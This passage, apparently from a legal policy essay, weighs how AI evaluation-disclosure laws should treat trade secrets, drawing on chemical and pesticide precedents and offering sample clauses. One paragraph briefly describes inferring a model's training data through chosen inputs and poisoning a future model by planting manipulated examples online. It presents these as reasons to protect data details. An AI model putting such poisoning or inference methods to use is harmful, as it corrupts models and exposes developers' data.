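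Three details of the chemical law would matter in an AI version. The first is what happens when officials fall behind. The EPA has to review every extension request, and its *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) says the agency will not release information until it has given notice and finished any review. A staff shortage therefore prolongs secrecy. The EPA already misses many of its TSCA deadlines, and its 2027 budget request would cut about 61 full-time positions from this work. An AI law could reverse the default, so that a redaction lapses unless the office has approved an extension.

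Second, when several filings claim the same chemical identity as confidential, the period of protection starts with the first approved claim, and later filings don't restart it. Likewise, a developer that uses one testing method for many models should not get a new period of secrecy with each report. Third, some TSCA claims never expire, including those for details of manufacturing processes. If an AI law made the same exception for testing methods, it would exempt from expiry the information most likely to stay secret.

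Ten years would also be far too long, because a lab that released a frontier model every seven weeks, as the leading labs did in early 2026, would release about 75 in that time.

A two-year limit would remove many of the old redactions that a later disclosure law would have to address, since a developer can hardly claim to have expected secrecy past the expiry date. But an expiry date can also strengthen a company's claim until that date arrives. TSCA provides, with exceptions, that approved information "shall be protected from disclosure" for ten years, an explicit assurance much like the one in *Monsanto*. If Congress opened those files after six years, a company could sue over the other four. The sample clause therefore disclaims any assurance during the two years.

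### Paying for what the state publishes

Musser's third recommendation is a way for companies to seek compensation without having to attack the law itself:

> A developer may claim payment for any competitive advantage it proves it lost because of publication under this act. A claim does not delay publication.

Musser cites the arbitration scheme in pesticide law as precedent. The sample's second sentence would help the state most in a later lawsuit because it pairs publication with a way to seek compensation. *Knick* probably lets a developer skip a state panel, so the state should make the panel quick enough that developers prefer to use it.

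Competitors paid the compensation under the pesticide scheme, but once an AI testing method is public, nobody can tell which rivals used it, so taxpayers pay instead. Legislators could also give the panel a pricing formula, which the pesticide law lacked, but they can't bind a court to it, because judges decide what just compensation means.

The clause does invite claims, and some legislators will also see it as an admission that they are taking property. But without it, a developer could still bring a claim and would have a better argument for an injunction. A state that publishes little beyond scores and risk judgments would rarely have to pay.

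### Disclosure in return for a benefit

A legislature can also avoid compulsion altogether:

> A court shall presume that a developer took reasonable care in testing a model if the developer published its full evaluation record for that model before release.

Hattingh cites a similar proposal for a federal AI liability law. It would offer developers a safe harbor in return for public disclosure, and would let them redact a trade secret only if it is "unrelated to the safety" of the product. Hattingh also mentions registration and, with less confidence, access to a particular market as possible benefits.

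Offering legal protection in exchange for disclosure is safer than offering market access because it avoids the dispute between the First and Ninth Circuits over whether permission to sell a legal product counts as a benefit. A developer that declines the offer keeps its secrets and can still sell its models, so it would be very hard for it to argue that the state took anything. It would also be harder to call the publication compelled speech.

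Offering developers protection from lawsuits in return for publishing test results is probably the easiest option to defend in court, but it may be the least useful to the public. A developer with alarming results could decline the offer and publish nothing. The offer would also weaken the rights of injured people, who would find it harder to win lawsuits against developers that accept. Legislators could let injured people win by proving carelessness, but the easier they make this, the less reason developers would have to accept.

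### Access for vetted researchers

Lawmakers could let some outsiders read what the public can't:

> The office shall give approved researchers access to unredacted evaluation records for safety research. Researchers may publish their findings but not the trade secrets. This section does not limit later publication of the records.

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to very large online platforms. Researchers vetted by a regulator can get platform data to study large-scale risks, but must commit to publishing their results free of charge. If a request would expose trade secrets, the platform can ask the regulator to change it, but must propose another way to provide the data.

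Because the researchers would have a duty of secrecy, the developer would lose little or no competitive advantage and would have a weak takings claim. It might sue anyway. In a case brought by EDF, a federal court ordered the EPA to produce about 84 unredacted notices for new chemicals, which the other side could see only under a protective order. Arkema, one of the companies that had filed the notices, sued in March 2026 to stop the disclosure. According to Steptoe, it argued that the order was too broad, that its safeguards were too weak, and that TSCA did not authorize the disclosure. The EPA missed its March deadline for producing the notices, the court moved the deadline to July 24, and Beveridge & Diamond expected a further delay. Arkema based its suit on the confidentiality statute and administrative law, so even a company without a good constitutional claim can delay limited access.

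Readers would still have to take the researchers' word for what the records show, much as they do now with METR's reports on Anthropic. A less obvious danger is that a statute binding researchers to secrecy also gives the developer an assurance, which after ten years it could cite as the basis for its expectation of secrecy. The last sentence of the sample is meant to prevent this.

### Whether confidentiality buys candor

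The case for a firm promise of confidentiality is stronger for AI than it was for many chemicals. AI developers lack the exclusive-use periods that drug and pesticide makers can fall back on, and Musser adds that small disclosures can do unusual damage in this industry. Someone with access to a model can use carefully chosen inputs to find out whether it was trained on particular data. Someone who learns how a developer collects data can plant manipulated examples online and wait for the next model to train on them. These are good security and commercial reasons to protect details about data.

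The other argument is that companies tell the government more when they trust it to keep their information confidential. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell makes this argument for the chemical industry, writing that companies spend millions of dollars on safety studies and need assurance that their data will be protected. The firm also objects to the EPA's practice of publishing full study reports.

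No study measuring whether weaker promises reduce what companies submit has come to light. The available evidence is indirect and mixed:

- Monsanto kept submitting data after 1978, though it needed registrations and got exclusive use for new active ingredients in return.
- From 1998, chemical companies volunteered test data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals, although TSCA did not protect health and safety studies. The industry declined to provide testing for about 300 others, according to GAO. Since the EPA was still accepting confidentiality claims on studies, companies may have felt safer than the statute made them.
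- Companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily before notifying the EPA. They had to hand over any test data they possessed but did not have to create any, so a company that ran no tests had nothing to disclose. Confidentiality for the rest of the notice did not change that.
- The Janssen official's advice to leave secrets out of European trial reports suggests that some companies may write down less when they expect publication.

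Weaker confidentiality promises therefore don't seem to stop companies from submitting the information they must provide to sell their products. But they may well affect how much companies write down and whether they run optional tests. That is a problem for AI because a developer decides what to put in its quarterly summary for California, and a summary written with publication in mind could be accurate but nearly useless. A duty to report fixed items, such as the score on a named test, leaves developers less room to withhold useful information.

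The candor argument is strongest where a company can withdraw, as it can from voluntary federal testing or from an evaluator it invited in. In those cases, a firm promise of confidentiality for a fixed period, like the five-year limit in federal research agreements, makes sense. The argument is weaker for reports that the law requires, because penalties can partly replace a promise as a reason to be candid.

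### Rules that need less disclosure

Musser's advice to rely less on disclosure draws on the case of an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants. Requiring such programs to be fair stopped looking like the obvious remedy when computer scientists proved that no algorithm can satisfy several intuitive measures of fairness at once if groups reoffend at different rates. Lawmakers then turned to bills that would reveal whether the training data were biased. Musser objects that revealing biased data doesn't end discrimination, and suggests using numerical performance standards or existing liability law instead.

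For frontier models, a performance standard might read:

> A developer may not release a model if, in the office's test, its safeguards fail in more than a set share of attempts to get help with biological weapons.

The developer would publish nothing, so it would have no claim over published secrets and little basis for a speech claim. But someone would have to choose the threshold, and a filter that stops 99 percent of attempts may still fail against one patient attacker. Officials would also have to run the test or see the results, which would put the results in government files and again raise the question of later disclosure. The public could not check the officials' work, and allowing such checks was one of the reasons the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto* for disclosing pesticide data.

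Liability doesn't require a number, but it applies after the harm. A company can't meaningfully compensate people for mass deaths, and the prospect of paying deters it less when the damage could exceed everything it owns. An injured person would also need the developer's test records to prove carelessness, and the developer could claim that those are trade secrets too.

Before passing its disclosure law, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill closer to what Musser recommends. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them liable for catastrophic harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.
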